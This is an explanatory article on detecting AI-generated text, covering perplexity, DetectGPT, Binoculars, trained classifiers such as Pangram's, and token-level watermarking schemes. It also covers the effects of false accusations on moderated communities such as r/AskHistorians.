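# Detecting AI-generated text at scale, and why accuracy matters for online communities

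## What counts as AI-generated text, and why do online communities care?

AI-generated text detection is the task of working out whether a person or a large language model, the kind of software behind ChatGPT and Claude, chose the words of a given text. Researchers were building tools for it by 2019, when the models were weak and few people had heard of them. It became a practical problem for websites after OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, and anyone could produce a fluent forum answer or encyclopedia entry in seconds. Discussion forums, question-and-answer sites and encyclopedias that rely on volunteers have since had to decide which uses of AI to allow, and what to do when they suspect a forbidden use.

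### How a language model writes

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it takes in everything written so far and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives an example that starts with "So long and thanks for" and limits the vocabulary to four candidates: "all" has a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. The software picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats the process. Always picking the most likely token produces generic, repetitive prose, so the software usually picks at random, with more likely tokens coming up more often. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the selection favors likely tokens. At a temperature of 0.5, the probability of "all" rises to 0.59, and at 0.1 it rises to 0.95.

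The finished text doesn't record those draws, and a person could have typed the same sentence. Software can look for signs of the model's involvement in two ways.

A detector classifies text using only the text itself, based on features such as how predictable the words are or how closely the style resembles known machine output. It doesn't need cooperation from the company that runs the model, but it can only infer whether a machine wrote the text.

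Axios' *Google DeepMind open sources its AI text watermarking tool* (2024) describes a watermark as a hidden pattern that the model's operator adds as the model writes, using a key to steer its choice among equally likely words. *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) explains that anyone with the key can later test for the pattern without running the model. The test works only on text from a model whose operator added the pattern.

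### From generated text to human text

Researchers have not agreed on what they are trying to detect. In *On the Detectability of LLM-Generated Text*, Geng and Poibeau (2025) compared the definitions in earlier surveys. One covers any text that a machine "produced, modified, or extended", which would include a paragraph corrected by an automatic grammar checker. Another covers only coherent and relevant content that a model generated. Geng and Poibeau also note that, under any definition, readers and detectors must judge how a text was produced from the text alone, and that human and machine texts overlap.

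A workable definition goes by the wording. AI-generated text is then text whose words a language model mostly chose, and mixed text is text that a person and a model wrote between them, or that one wrote and the other edited. Saha, Juneja and colleagues (2026), in *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable*, laid out the range in five steps. They worked with peer reviews, the assessments that scientists write of one another's papers, and started from 3,499 reviews dating from 2017 or earlier, too old for any model to have helped. The steps run from least human involvement to most:

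1. A model writes the review from the paper and the conference's official guidelines.
2. A model does the same with extra advice on good reviewing, but still with no opinion from a person.
3. A model receives the key points of a human review and expands them. The points averaged 163 words and the resulting reviews 679.
4. A model receives a complete human review and improves its grammar, flow and clarity, under instructions to keep the content.
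5. A person writes the review alone.

Most people would call the first two AI-generated and the last human. The cases in between are harder to classify, and much of what people do with these models falls there. About two-thirds of the writing tasks people bring to ChatGPT are requests to edit, critique or translate text they supplied, according to the United Nations University's summary *What over 2.5 billion daily messages reveal about how people use ChatGPT*. That figure counts requests, not published posts, so it doesn't give the share of mixed text on any website, but it does mean moderators should expect to see mixed text often.

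A yes-or-no verdict doesn't suit human writing that a model has lightly edited. *Almost AI, Almost Human* (Saha and Feizi, 2025) shows a diary entry before and after a model gave it an "extremely minor" polish. The changes are mostly commas, capital letters and small repairs to sentences. The result is no longer untouched human writing, but calling it AI-generated would mislead almost any reader. Two commercial detectors, Pangram and GPTZero, can answer "mixed", but Saha and colleagues found that they labelled 3.1% and 3.4% of the polished human reviews simply "AI".

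AI-edited text differs in style from AI-generated text and is not just a weaker version of it. *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (Shan, Lee and Hao, 2026) measured 14 features of style in tens of thousands of human and generated texts and about 273,000 edited ones. Generated text had a more varied vocabulary than human text and higher entropy, meaning it used words more evenly. Editing raised variety only slightly and lowered entropy. The features distinguished edited text from generated text fairly well, but from human text much less well.

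AI editing can change a text substantially. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) compared model and human edits of the same human-written essays. It reports that the models' versions differed greatly from both the drafts and what a human editor would have produced, and that the models roughly doubled the use of both positive and negative emotional language. The writer's instructions also matter. In the peer-review experiments, a reviewer who uploaded the paper along with the draft, or who forgot to ask the model to preserve the content, could get back a review with new points in it. Someone who sincerely reports that the AI "only polished" a post may therefore be mistaken about how much of it changed.

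Some researchers have therefore stopped classifying text as simply human or AI-generated. *MixDetect* (2026) describes earlier systems that label text as human, AI-generated or mixed, or that score how heavily a model edited it, and tries to locate the AI's edits word by word. But more detailed measurement does not settle which uses of AI a community should allow. For example, when a model translates a person's German answer into English, all the ideas are still the person's even though the model chose every English word.

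### The two ways of being wrong

Even with the mixed cases set aside, a detector can fail in two directions. Suppose that a forum checks 100 human-written posts and 100 AI-generated ones, with these invented results:

| | Flagged as AI | Passed as human |
|---|---|---|
| 100 human-written posts | 2 | 98 |
| 100 AI-generated posts | 90 | 10 |

The false positive rate is the share of human-written texts that the detector flags as AI, here 2%. The false negative rate is the share of AI-generated texts that it passes as human, here 10%. A single accuracy figure, here 94%, doesn't show how the errors divide between human-written and AI-generated texts, which determines whom they harm.

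Most detectors give a text a score and flag it if the score is above a threshold that someone has chosen. Raising the threshold lowers the false positive rate but raises the false negative rate. Saha and colleagues set the thresholds for three freely available detectors so high that they flagged none of the human reviews in a trial batch. At that setting, the best of the three, Fast-DetectGPT, caught only 70% of the fully AI-generated reviews.

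The reliability of a flag also depends on the base rate, the true share of AI-generated texts among all the texts checked. In the table, the base rate is one half, and 2 of the 92 flagged posts, or about 2%, are human. If the forum had received the same 100 human posts but only 10 AI-generated ones, the same detector would flag 2 human posts and 9 AI-generated ones, so 2 of 11 flags, or 18%, would be wrong.

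The table has no separate row for mixed text, and which row it belongs in depends on the community's rules. Saha and colleagues count an AI-polished review as human because many conferences permit polishing, so they treat flagging it as an error. At a conference that forbids all use of language models, failing to flag the same review would be the error.

### What communities stand to lose

Accuracy is the most obvious worry for a site that exists to inform. Lloyd, Reagle and Naaman interviewed fifteen moderators on the discussion site Reddit for *There Has To Be a Lot That We're Missing* (2025), and several raised this concern. A moderator of r/AskHistorians, a Reddit forum where experts answer questions about history, objected to invented citations, which make an answer look researched and could undermine readers' trust in the forum. Encyclopedias are vulnerable to the same problem, since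 readers of Wikipedia rely on being able to trace a claim to its source. *LLMs in Wikipedia* (2025) reports interviews in which contributors objected, among other things, that language models have no sources. The Reddit interviews date from the summer of 2023, though, and the models of 2026 make far fewer errors of this kind.

Generated answers also have an advantage in speed, which better models would not remove. Gilbert (2026), a researcher of online communities and an r/AskHistorians moderator, describes the problem in *Millions of Volunteers Are Keeping the Internet Human. For Now*. Reddit promotes posts that collect votes, and earlier posts have longer to collect them. A generated answer is ready at once and can take attention from the thorough answer that a historian needs time to write. Moderators try to prevent this by removing weak answers quickly, but they have a fixed number of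 volunteer hours. Gilbert's team used to spend those hours judging expertise, and now it also has to judge whether the author is human. The team also needed help from Reddit's staff to stop an attack by automated accounts posting ChatGPT's output.

Other communities would object to AI-generated posts even if they were accurate and infrequent. On r/changemyview, people state an opinion and invite others to argue them out of it. One of its moderators told Lloyd and colleagues that this makes no sense when the opinion is ChatGPT's, because the poster has not stated a view that anyone could change. A moderator of r/WritingPrompts, where people practise writing fiction, similarly said that a member who feeds the prompt to a model gets no practice. These forums offer contact with other people, or the chance to improve at something alongside them, and undetected AI text makes members doubt that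 they are getting it.

Suspicion of AI use also harms people who are wrongly accused. Gilbert reports that members of r/AskHistorians increasingly accuse one another of being or using AI, and that the targets are often real people with expertise. One was a famous historian who had taken part in the forum for years. The moderators delete public accusations, but they have also banned real people whom they mistook for bots. Some of those wrongly accused then withdraw from the community, which loses their knowledge. In Gilbert's experience, the accusations are most often made against people who are still learning English, especially those from former Commonwealth countries, and people with disabilities. This is one moderator's account and includes no counts, but it is somewhat more credible because Gilbert admits to having helped cause the harm.

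The same groups have some of the best reasons to use a language model. Geng and Poibeau note that non-native speakers may use one to translate or rephrase otherwise original work, and that this can bring a wider range of people into a professional community. Several of the Reddit moderators agreed, even though Lloyd and colleagues chose them because their forums restricted AI. One from r/AskHistorians described an expert on German history with poor English who writes an answer in German and has ChatGPT translate it, and called this "a perfectly viable way" to use the tool. An r/changemyview moderator thought AI was useful for people who write badly, as long as the post was still sufficiently in their own words. Others allow no exceptions, and the r/WritingPrompts moderator rejected the argument that banning ChatGPT is like banning a spellchecker.

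A blanket ban is at least easy to state. A rule that permits AI translation but forbids AI generation is kinder to the German historian, but it requires moderators to distinguish two kinds of text that can look the same. In October 2026, the moderators of r/opensource, a Reddit forum for freely shared software, decided they could not do this. Zorz (2026) reports in *r/opensource bans AI projects, and solo devs go down with them* that the moderators used their new rules to tell people who do not speak English to "find a different community", because moderators "cannot distinguish between AI-written and AI ...". Another moderator of the forum, who had learned of the change only from an automatic notification, publicly objected to the rule and its wording.

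## How does a detector recognise machine-written text that carries no mark?

Text generation favours tokens to which the language model assigns a high probability, so generated text tends to contain fewer surprising words than human prose. The first widely used detectors relied on this difference. Such a detector runs a text through a language model and uses the probability of each token to check whether the text is unusually predictable. GPTZero began this way, but it and its competitor Pangram now use neural networks trained on large collections of human and AI-generated text.

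### Perplexity and burstiness

Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a given language model. At each position, the model assigns a probability to the token that actually comes next. If a text has n tokens and their probabilities are p₁, p₂ and so on up to pₙ, then

perplexity = 2^(−(log₂ p₁ + log₂ p₂ + … + log₂ pₙ) / n)

Suppose a text has four tokens, with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/2 and 1/8. Their base-2 logarithms are −1, −2, −1 and −3, which add up to −7, so the exponent is 7/4, or 1.75. The perplexity is 2^1.75, about 3.4. This means the model's average uncertainty was the same as for a choice among about 3.4 equally likely tokens. If the last token's probability had also been 1/2, the perplexity would have been about 2.4. Researchers often use the exponent itself, called the log-perplexity, which is the average surprise per token.

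GPTZero's *How do I interpret burstiness or perplexity?* uses the example of a sentence that starts "Hi there, I am an AI". If the next word is "assistant", the perplexity is low. If it is "detector", the perplexity is much higher and a human author is more likely. One word is weak evidence, but the differences add up over several hundred words. The company's rule of thumb was that a text with a perplexity above 85 was more likely than not written by a human, though it cautioned that the measure has no absolute scale. A different scoring model would give the same text a different number.

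GPTZero also used burstiness, the variation of perplexity across a text. For example, one text might have four sentences with perplexities of 10, 60, 20 and 30, and another might have 28, 32, 30 and 30. Both average 30, but the standard deviation, a common measure of spread, is about 19 for the first and 1.4 for the second, so the first looks more human by this measure. The company reasoned that people vary their vocabulary and sentence structure a lot within a document, while a model applies the same rule to every word it chooses.

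Human writing can be predictable too. Simple prose has a low perplexity whoever writes it, and so do famous documents, because language models learn to predict their training data, where those documents appear many times. Pangram, which sells a competing method, says this is why perplexity detectors flag the Declaration of Independence as AI-generated. The explanation is sound, and academic researchers ran into the same problem with their own detector, Binoculars.

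The calculation also works best with the model that wrote the text, but companies often keep the necessary probabilities private. Bradley Emi and Max Spero of Pangram Labs make this point in *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier* (2024), which describes the company's first detector. They expected probability-based methods to get worse as models improved, because a detector would be using a weaker model to predict the output of a stronger one. GPTZero stopped using both perplexity and burstiness in autumn 2023.

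### DetectGPT: comparing a text with its own rewrites

Mitchell, Lee and colleagues (2023) proposed in *DetectGPT* that generated text tends to sit at a local peak of probability, so changing a few words usually makes it less likely under the model that wrote it. People don't choose their words by the model's probabilities, so a small change to human text may raise or lower its probability.

DetectGPT is a zero-shot test, meaning that it needs no training on labelled examples of human and AI-generated text. It works in four steps:

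1. A helper model, T5, makes slightly altered copies of the text. In the main demonstration, it replaced two-word stretches covering 15% of the words, and did this 100 times for each text.
2. The suspected source model calculates the log-probability of the original and of every copy.
3. The detector subtracts the copies' average from the original's figure.
4. It divides the result by the standard deviation of the copies' figures and flags the text if the answer is above a threshold.

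The third step gives what Mitchell and colleagues call the perturbation discrepancy. If x is the original and x′ stands for the altered copies, then

d(x) = log p(x) − average of log p(x′)

In an invented example, a generated text has a log-probability of −200 and its reworded copies average −215, a discrepancy of 15. A human text has a log-probability of −260 and its copies average −261, a discrepancy of 1. DetectGPT measures how steeply the probability falls when the wording changes, which mathematicians would call the curvature of the probability function around the text. It ignores the human text's lower overall probability.

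Mitchell and colleagues tested the idea on 500 news articles and on articles that four models wrote from the opening words of the originals. The discrepancy was consistently larger for the generated articles. A detector that used only overall probability would have missed this difference.

The method is slow because the model has to score 100 extra texts to judge one. *Fast-DetectGPT* (2023) avoids most of that work by examining the probability of each token separately instead of scoring complete rewrites. More fundamentally, DetectGPT was designed to test whether one particular model wrote a text, so it needs that model's probabilities, which OpenAI did not provide for ChatGPT. Detectors can substitute another model, but then the peak they are looking for may be in a different place.

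### Binoculars: allowing for an unusual prompt

A detector normally sees the answer but not the prompt that produced it. Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2024), in *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars*, call the resulting difficulty "the capybara problem". They asked GPT-4 for a few sentences about a capybara astrophysicist, and it wrote about a Dr. Capy Cosmos who studied black holes. Anyone who knew the prompt would expect those words, but a scoring model that has only the answer rates them as very unlikely, because capybaras and astrophysics rarely appear together.

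The scoring model gave this passage a log-perplexity of 2.20, well above the average for both human and machine text. A simple perplexity test would therefore have wrongly classified it as human, as DetectGPT did. Prompts can also lower perplexity. A model asked to continue "1, 2, 3," will probably write "4, 5, 6", which is extremely predictable, but a person would probably write the same thing.

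Hans and colleagues' solution was to estimate how surprising a passage on that subject ought to be, and to judge the actual wording against that estimate. Their detector, Binoculars, uses two closely related language models. The detector calculates how surprising one model's predictions for the next token are to the other, averaged over all positions in the text. If M₁(v) and M₂(v) are the probabilities that the two models give to a candidate token v, then

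log cross-perplexity = −(1/n) × the sum, over all n positions and all candidates v, of M₁(v) × log M₂(v)

The Binoculars score is the ratio of the two quantities:

B = log-perplexity / log cross-perplexity

The text's tokens affect the numerator directly, but they affect the denominator only by setting the context for later predictions. If the subject is strange enough that many different words could plausibly come next, both numbers rise and the ratio stays about the same.

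The four-token example from earlier had a log-perplexity of 1.75. If its log cross-perplexity is also 1.75, the score is 1.0, which is about the average for human text. If the log cross-perplexity is 2.5, the score is 0.70, and Binoculars flags the text as AI because the score is below its threshold of 0.901. Four tokens are far too few for a verdict, but the example shows how the same perplexity can lead to opposite results. The capybara passage scored 0.73, which implies a log cross-perplexity of about 3.0. Its wording was unusual by ordinary standards, but much less unusual than expected for its subject.

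The correction does not help with famous texts. Binoculars gave the US Constitution a score of 0.76, clearly on the machine side, and also flagged two of the ten other famous texts that Hans and colleagues tried. Random strings of tokens, which no person would write as prose, scored about 1.35 and passed as human. Both results make sense because the score estimates whether a language model similar to the two inside the detector could plausibly have produced the text. A model that has memorised the Constitution could produce it very easily.

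### Classifiers trained on examples

Developers can also let a neural network find the differences between human and AI text, rather than choosing a statistic in advance. To train a supervised classifier, they collect texts whose origin they know, label each one human or AI, and repeatedly adjust the network until its scores match the labels. Most start with a model already trained on general language and train it further on this task.

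This approach is older than ChatGPT. *Real, Fake, or Manipulated* (2025) describes a 2019 detector from OpenAI, built on the language model RoBERTa and trained on the output of GPT-2, an early predecessor of ChatGPT. A later detector was trained on 40,000 questions, each answered by both people and ChatGPT. OpenAI released another classifier in 2023 but withdrew it the same year because of its low accuracy.

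A network will use any difference that separates the human examples from the AI ones, including accidental differences. If the human texts are mostly restaurant reviews and the AI texts mostly essays, it may learn to recognise essays instead of AI writing. *Specificity Bias and the Wikipedia Paradox* (2026) mentions a subtler case. Detectors often accept only a limited number of tokens, so developers cut long texts. If the cuts fall in the middle of sentences more often in one set than in the other, the network can get the right answers by checking whether a text ends with a full stop.

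Pangram's first defence against such shortcuts was to pair every human text with an AI text that differed from it mainly in wording. Emi and Spero generated the AI text with what they call a mirror prompt. For a human review, the prompt asks a model to review the same business, with the same star rating and at about the same length. For an essay, one prompt asks the model to suggest a title for it, and another asks for a new essay with that title. They also removed openings such as "Sure, here is an essay", which the network would otherwise have learned to rely on.

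Their second technique was hard-negative mining. A "negative" here is a human text, and a "hard" one is a human text that the detector wrongly flags. Emi and Spero had about 28 million human documents from 2021 or earlier, but found that adding more of them at random soon stopped helping. Performance levelled off at around 40,000 examples for each type of writing. They suspected that most texts were so easy to classify that the network had nothing more to learn from them, so they went looking for difficult ones:

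1. They trained a first network on randomly chosen human texts and their AI counterparts.
2. They ran it on the rest of the human documents and collected the ones that it wrongly called AI.
3. They generated an AI counterpart for each of these, added both to the training set, and trained the network again.
4. They repeated the process until the results stopped improving.

The new counterparts matter as much as the wrongly flagged texts. Suppose the first network wrongly flags many formulaic hotel reviews written by people. If the developers added only those reviews to the training set, the next network could learn to pass every formulaic hotel review, including AI-written ones. With matching AI reviews in the set too, it has to find some other difference. Emi and Spero report that the procedure cut the false positive rate on human documents they had set aside from 2.29% to 0.02%. This is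 the company's own measurement, but it compares two versions of one detector on the same kind of material, so it is reasonable evidence that the procedure works.

### From a verdict to a degree

These early classifiers sorted texts into human and AI, which left no suitable label for mixed text. Pangram changed its method in *EditLens* (Thai, Emi and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind its current detectors. *EditLens* again started its training data with human texts and AI counterparts, then added versions of the human texts that models had edited, using a set of 303 instructions ranging from small corrections to complete rewrites.

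Thai and colleagues also labelled each edited text by how much the AI had changed. They compared it with the original, for instance by converting both into lists of numbers that represent their meaning and measuring the distance between them. The network receives only the edited text and learns to predict that distance. Its output runs from 0 for fully human text to 1 for fully AI-generated text. To check these distances, Thai and colleagues asked three people experienced with AI writing to choose the more heavily edited text in each pair. The researchers counted the automatic measure as a fourth judge and found moderate agreement among the four.

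The score seems to track AI style rather than editing in general. It rose by 0.38 on average when a model edited human text, but barely changed when a model edited text that was already AI-generated. When human experts edited AI-generated text, the score fell in 89% of cases.

Pangram released two small, open detection models in March 2026, according to its *Articles by Katherine Thai*. Researchers can download them, run them on a laptop and train their own. Pangram warns against using these open models to enforce rules on AI use in schools or workplaces.

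Detectors may not always need specialised training. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI* (2026) reports that the best general-purpose models from companies such as Google now match trained detectors, although models with freely downloadable weights still trail. In principle, a community could judge posts with the same kind of chatbot that writes them.

### Why detectors need retraining

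A classifier is trained to recognise AI writing only from the models in its training data. If a new model writes differently enough, the classifier may classify its text as human. Ren, Raghavan and Garg (2026) measured this in *Hitting a Moving Target* with classifiers trained on sentences from scientific abstracts. The classifiers did well on the model they were trained to recognise but often poorly on others. For example, one trained on text from Meta's Llama 3.3 caught only 55% of the sentences written by OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b.

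Commercial detectors face the same problem on a larger scale. When OpenAI released GPT 5.4 in March 2026, Ren and colleagues had it rewrite scientific abstracts and ran the results through Pangram. Pangram labelled only 34% of them as AI-generated or AI-assisted, although it was close to perfect on text from older models. In its own tests at the time, Pangram had reported catching 99.5% of GPT 5.4's text. Ren and colleagues could not explain the gap, but suggest that the length of their texts or their unusual prompt might have contributed.

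When Pangram (2026) announced version 3.3 in May, it acknowledged that its detector had been passing some text from the latest OpenAI and Anthropic models as human. It reported that the new version was three times better at detecting GPT-5.5 Pro and more than four times better at detecting Claude Opus 4.7. Ren and colleagues also saw a large improvement on GPT-5.4 after the update. For about two months, then, a detector with an excellent record was poor at detecting text from a popular new model in at least some uses.

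Retraining a detector for a new AI model is relatively easy, because the developer can send the model mirror prompts and know where every response came from. Changes in human writing are harder to follow, because any text published after 2022 might be AI-generated. To estimate the effect, Ren and colleagues imagined that language models had become common in 2010, leaving developers no reliable human text from later years. They trained a detector on abstracts from 2010 and tested it on newer ones. It correctly recognised 86% of human sentences from 2010 but only 73% of those from 2020. Vocabulary and fashions had changed, and the detector treated some of the change as a sign of AI.

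Ren and colleagues used small classifiers and single sentences in their experiment, so those percentages do not describe a commercial product. A separate comparison of recent abstracts suggested that Pangram's larger detector had so far performed well despite the drift. But the problem grows every year, and the only solution they know of is to pay people to write new text under conditions that rule out AI.

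Zero-shot tests don't need retraining on labelled examples, which Mitchell and colleagues considered a main advantage of DetectGPT. But they depend on the detector's model resembling the one that wrote the text, and they become less reliable as that resemblance weakens. Hans and colleagues suspect that Binoculars works across many models because developers build those models from nearly identical components and train them on much the same web pages. Ren and colleagues found that Fast-DetectGPT also performed poorly on unfamiliar text.

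They propose letting the detector learn from the texts that people submit to it. Suppose a site receives thousands of unlabelled posts, some by people and some by a new model. The new model's posts resemble one another, so a detector that has a collection of known human writing can look for a group of posts that does not fit it, and adjust accordingly. In the experiments, this worked nearly as well as, and sometimes better than, training on labelled text from the new model. It requires a large batch of posts, so it would suit a platform better than a teacher with a single essay.

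### What a detector can tell the person it flags

People whose posts are flagged usually want to know why, and some detection methods make this easier to explain than others. Perplexity is the most transparent, because a moderator can show the writer the probability of every word, and anyone with the same model can repeat the calculation. DetectGPT's operator can show the writer the altered copies and the model's scores, which were lower than the original's for nearly all of them. In both cases, the writer can check the calculation but has no good way to dispute the conclusion, because the words may be predictable even if a person wrote all of them.

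Binoculars adds another layer of calculation, and Hans and colleagues state that it offers no explanation of its verdict on any given text. Its score can be split into contributions from individual tokens, but few people accused of using ChatGPT would find this informative, because each contribution depends on the full set of predictions that two models made at that point.

Even the developer of a trained classifier cannot point to the rule it applied, because the network's behaviour is spread over millions or billions of numerical weights. Researchers can, however, describe what such a network might be responding to. Shan and colleagues found that "notably" was 27 times as common in AI-edited text as in human text, and "consequently" was 21 times as common. They note that EditLens can pick up such patterns because it works on the words themselves, whereas their 14 measures of style miss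 them. These findings do not show that a particular "notably" caused a particular flag, and people used the word long before ChatGPT.

Several general techniques try to fill this gap. Two of the best known, LIME and SHAP, estimate how much each part of a text contributed to the result, typically by removing or changing words and recording how the score changes. A third, Anchor, searches for a small set of words that is enough to determine the verdict. In *An Evaluation of Explanation Methods for Black-Box Detectors of Machine-Generated Text*, Schoenegger, Xia and Roth (2024) carried out the first systematic test of all three on AI-text detectors. They point out that researchers had mostly evaluated these techniques on tasks that people find intuitive. Anyone can see that something is wrong if an image classifier reports a dog and the explanation highlights the background, but it is much harder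 to judge whether a highlighted "therefore" is good evidence that a forum post is machine-written.

For each word, *MixDetect* predicts whether an AI edited that part of the text and how heavily, then multiplies the two predictions. A moderator can then see that the suspected editing is concentrated in, say, the last paragraph, and ask the writer about it. This is more useful than a single number for the whole post, but it doesn't explain what the detector found in those passages.

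A general-purpose chatbot will give reasons for its answer in plain English, but those reasons are also generated text and may have little to do with how the model reached that answer. A confident paragraph about "formulaic transitions" could persuade a moderator without being any more reliable than a bare score.

Scores are also easy to misread. An EditLens score of 0.6 is a prediction of how far the text has moved from a human original that the detector has never seen. It does not mean that AI wrote 60% of the words, or that there is a 60% chance that AI was involved. *Claiming to Detect AI-Written Texts* (2026) makes a similar point about Pangram's percentages, which are the detector's output, not an independently established share of AI text. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) likewise treats the results of seven detectors as evidence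 about style, not as proof of who wrote something.

In *EditLens Accepted Into ICLR 2026*, Pangram writes that it does not claim to have a "secret sauce" or a "magic black box", and that others can replicate its research. Publishing the method is valuable because outsiders can look for systematic errors, but a writer whose text is flagged still doesn't learn why. Emi and Spero advise against using their detector as the only evidence of plagiarism.

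Running a second detector can help if it works in a different way. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) combined the open version of Pangram with Binoculars to estimate how much of the web is AI-generated. They decided against adding the commercial version as a third source because its errors were too similar to the open version's. A moderator who checks a suspicious post with two detectors trained on similar examples may get the same wrong answer from both.

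## How does a text watermark work?

A detector looks for differences between human and AI writing, but a watermark test looks only for the pattern that the model's operator added. In most schemes, software combines a secret key with the last few tokens to produce numbers that look random, and uses these numbers to help choose the next token. To test a finished text, someone with the key recalculates the numbers and measures how well the tokens agree with them, without needing to know the prompt. Schemes differ mainly in how the numbers influence the choice of token.

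### Green and red lists

Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, begin with a simple version. Before the model produces each token, the software takes three steps:

1. It runs the preceding token through a hash function, which converts it into a number. In a private watermark, this calculation also includes the key.
2. It uses the number to split the vocabulary at random into a green list and a red list. The green list's share of the vocabulary is γ (gamma), for example one half.
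3. It lets the model choose only from the green list.

A person who knows nothing about the lists will use a red token about half the time. The chance of writing 16 tokens without a red one is 1/2¹⁶, or about 1 in 65,000, so even a short post could be identified. The drawback is that the only right word is sometimes red. "Obama" nearly always follows "Barack", but half of all possible splits would put it on the red list.

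Kirchenbauer and colleagues therefore recommend a softer rule that favours green tokens without banning red ones. It adds a constant, δ (delta), to the model's raw score for each green token before the software converts the scores into probabilities. When δ is 2, this multiplies the weight of every green token by about 7.4. If "grey" is green, "overcast" is red and the two are equally likely, the probability of "grey" rises from 50% to 88%. If "Obama" is red but has a probability of 99.9%, its probability remains at least 99.3%.

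To test a text of T tokens, the software works out which list each token was on and counts the green ones, G. It then calculates

z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1−γ))

Unmarked text should contain about γT green tokens, and z is the number of standard deviations by which the actual count exceeds this. If γ is 0.5 and 130 of 200 tokens are green, the count is 30 above the expected 100 and the standard deviation is 7.07, so z is about 4.2. Kirchenbauer and colleagues use a threshold of 4, which unmarked text should exceed only about once in 30,000 tests, so this text counts as watermarked. The same 65% share in a text of 25 tokens gives a z of only 1.5, which about one unmarked text in 15 would reach by chance. For a given share of green tokens, z grows with the square root of the length, so a text with 65% green tokens needs about 178 tokens to reach the threshold.

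In the main experiment, a small model from Meta, OPT-1.3B, wrote about 500 continuations of news articles, each 200 tokens long, with δ set to 2. On average, about 160 of the 200 tokens were green, and the test caught 98.4% of the texts. The texts it missed mostly had low entropy, which means the model had little choice at each step. In typical failures, the model was reproducing human text it had memorised. The test caught all of the three-quarters of texts with the highest entropy.

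The false positive rate doesn't depend on how a person writes. Plain prose by someone still learning English is predictable, but it is no more likely to match a secret list than any other writing. The same is true of the US Constitution, which Binoculars misclassified as machine text. The main exception is repetition. If "Obama" happens to be green after "Barack", an article that uses the name forty times gets forty green tokens from one coincidence. Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggest counting each such pair only once.

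### Replacing the random draw

Boosting green tokens changes the model's probabilities, so it may make the text worse. Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist then on leave to work at OpenAI, had already worked out how to avoid this. He described the idea in a November 2022 talk, *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism*.

A language model's software already uses random numbers to pick tokens. Aaronson's scheme doesn't change the token probabilities, but it replaces the random numbers with ones calculated from the key and the preceding tokens. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) compares this to playing Monopoly with the digits of pi instead of dice. The game is just as unpredictable for the players, but someone who knew pi could later recognise its digits in the moves.

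Aaronson explained the exact rule in an interview with the podcast AXRP (2023). Suppose that the model gives candidate token i a probability of pᵢ. The key and the preceding tokens determine a number rᵢ for it, between 0 and 1. The software picks the token with the largest value of

rᵢ^(1/pᵢ)

For example, suppose "grey" has a probability of 0.7 and a number of 0.6, while "overcast" has a probability of 0.3 and a number of 0.7. The rule gives "grey" 0.6^(1/0.7), or about 0.48, and "overcast" 0.7^(1/0.3), or about 0.30, so it picks "grey" despite the lower number. "Overcast" would need a number above about 0.80 to be picked. The rule can pick an unlikely token only if its number is very close to 1. Aaronson showed that if the numbers look random to an observer, the rule picks each token with exactly its original probability, so over many different contexts it still picks "overcast" 30% of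 the time.

The tester knows the key and can recalculate r for every token in the text. Chosen tokens tend to have high numbers, so the score adds up

log(1/(1−r))

over the whole text. With natural logarithms, unmarked text scores 1 per token on average. If the model had an even choice between two tokens, the average for the winner is 1.5. If only one token was possible, the average is 1, exactly as in unmarked text, because the software would have picked that token whatever its number was.

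Aaronson also proved how much text the test needs. If the average entropy per token is h and the acceptable chance of a wrong answer is α, the number of tokens grows in proportion to

(1/h²) × log(1/α)

Halving the entropy therefore quadruples the length needed. Cutting the chance of error from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in a million only doubles the length. In OpenAI's prototype, which the company never released, a few hundred tokens were enough for a reasonable signal.

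The designer also has to decide how many tokens should determine each number. The prototype used runs of five tokens, made up of the candidate and the four before it. Shorter runs repeat more often, which makes the pattern the key creates easier to notice, but the longer the run, the more of the following tokens' numbers change when someone edits a word. Aaronson advised making the runs as long as possible, but shorter than the expected distance between a user's edits.

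### The SynthID-Text tournament

SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind developed for its Gemini chatbot, also preserves the model's average probabilities, but chooses tokens by a knockout tournament. Dathathri and colleagues describe a small version with three rounds:

1. The software hashes the last four tokens together with the key to produce a seed.
2. From the seed, it gives every token in the vocabulary three scores, one for each round. Each score is 0 or 1, like a coin flip.
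3. It draws eight candidates according to the model's probabilities. The same token can appear more than once.
4. It pairs the candidates at random. In each pair, the one with the higher first-round score goes through, and a coin flip settles ties.
5. The four winners meet in new pairs and compete on their second-round scores. The last two compete on their third-round scores, and the winner becomes the next token.

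The test recalculates these scores and averages them over all tokens and rounds. For unmarked text, the average should be close to 0.5. The expected score of a watermarked token is easiest to work out for a single round with two candidates.

Let p stand for the probability of each possible token, and let Σp² be the sum of the squares of these probabilities. This sum is the chance that the software draws the same token twice. In that case the tournament has nothing to choose between, and the winner scores 1/2 on average. If the tokens differ, the winner scores 0 only when both candidates have a 0, which happens a quarter of the time, so its average is 3/4. Together this gives

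expected score = ½ × Σp² + ¾ × (1 − Σp²) = 1/2 + (1 − Σp²)/4

| The model's choice of next token | Σp² | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| "Grey" or "overcast", 0.5 each | 0.50 | 0.625 |
| The four words that might follow "So long and thanks for" | 0.33 | 0.667 |
| One word at 0.9, another at 0.1 | 0.82 | 0.545 |
| One word at 0.99, another at 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.505 |

A single round can't push the expected score above 0.75, however many good options there are for the next word. When the next word is nearly certain, the score is almost the same as for text without a watermark.

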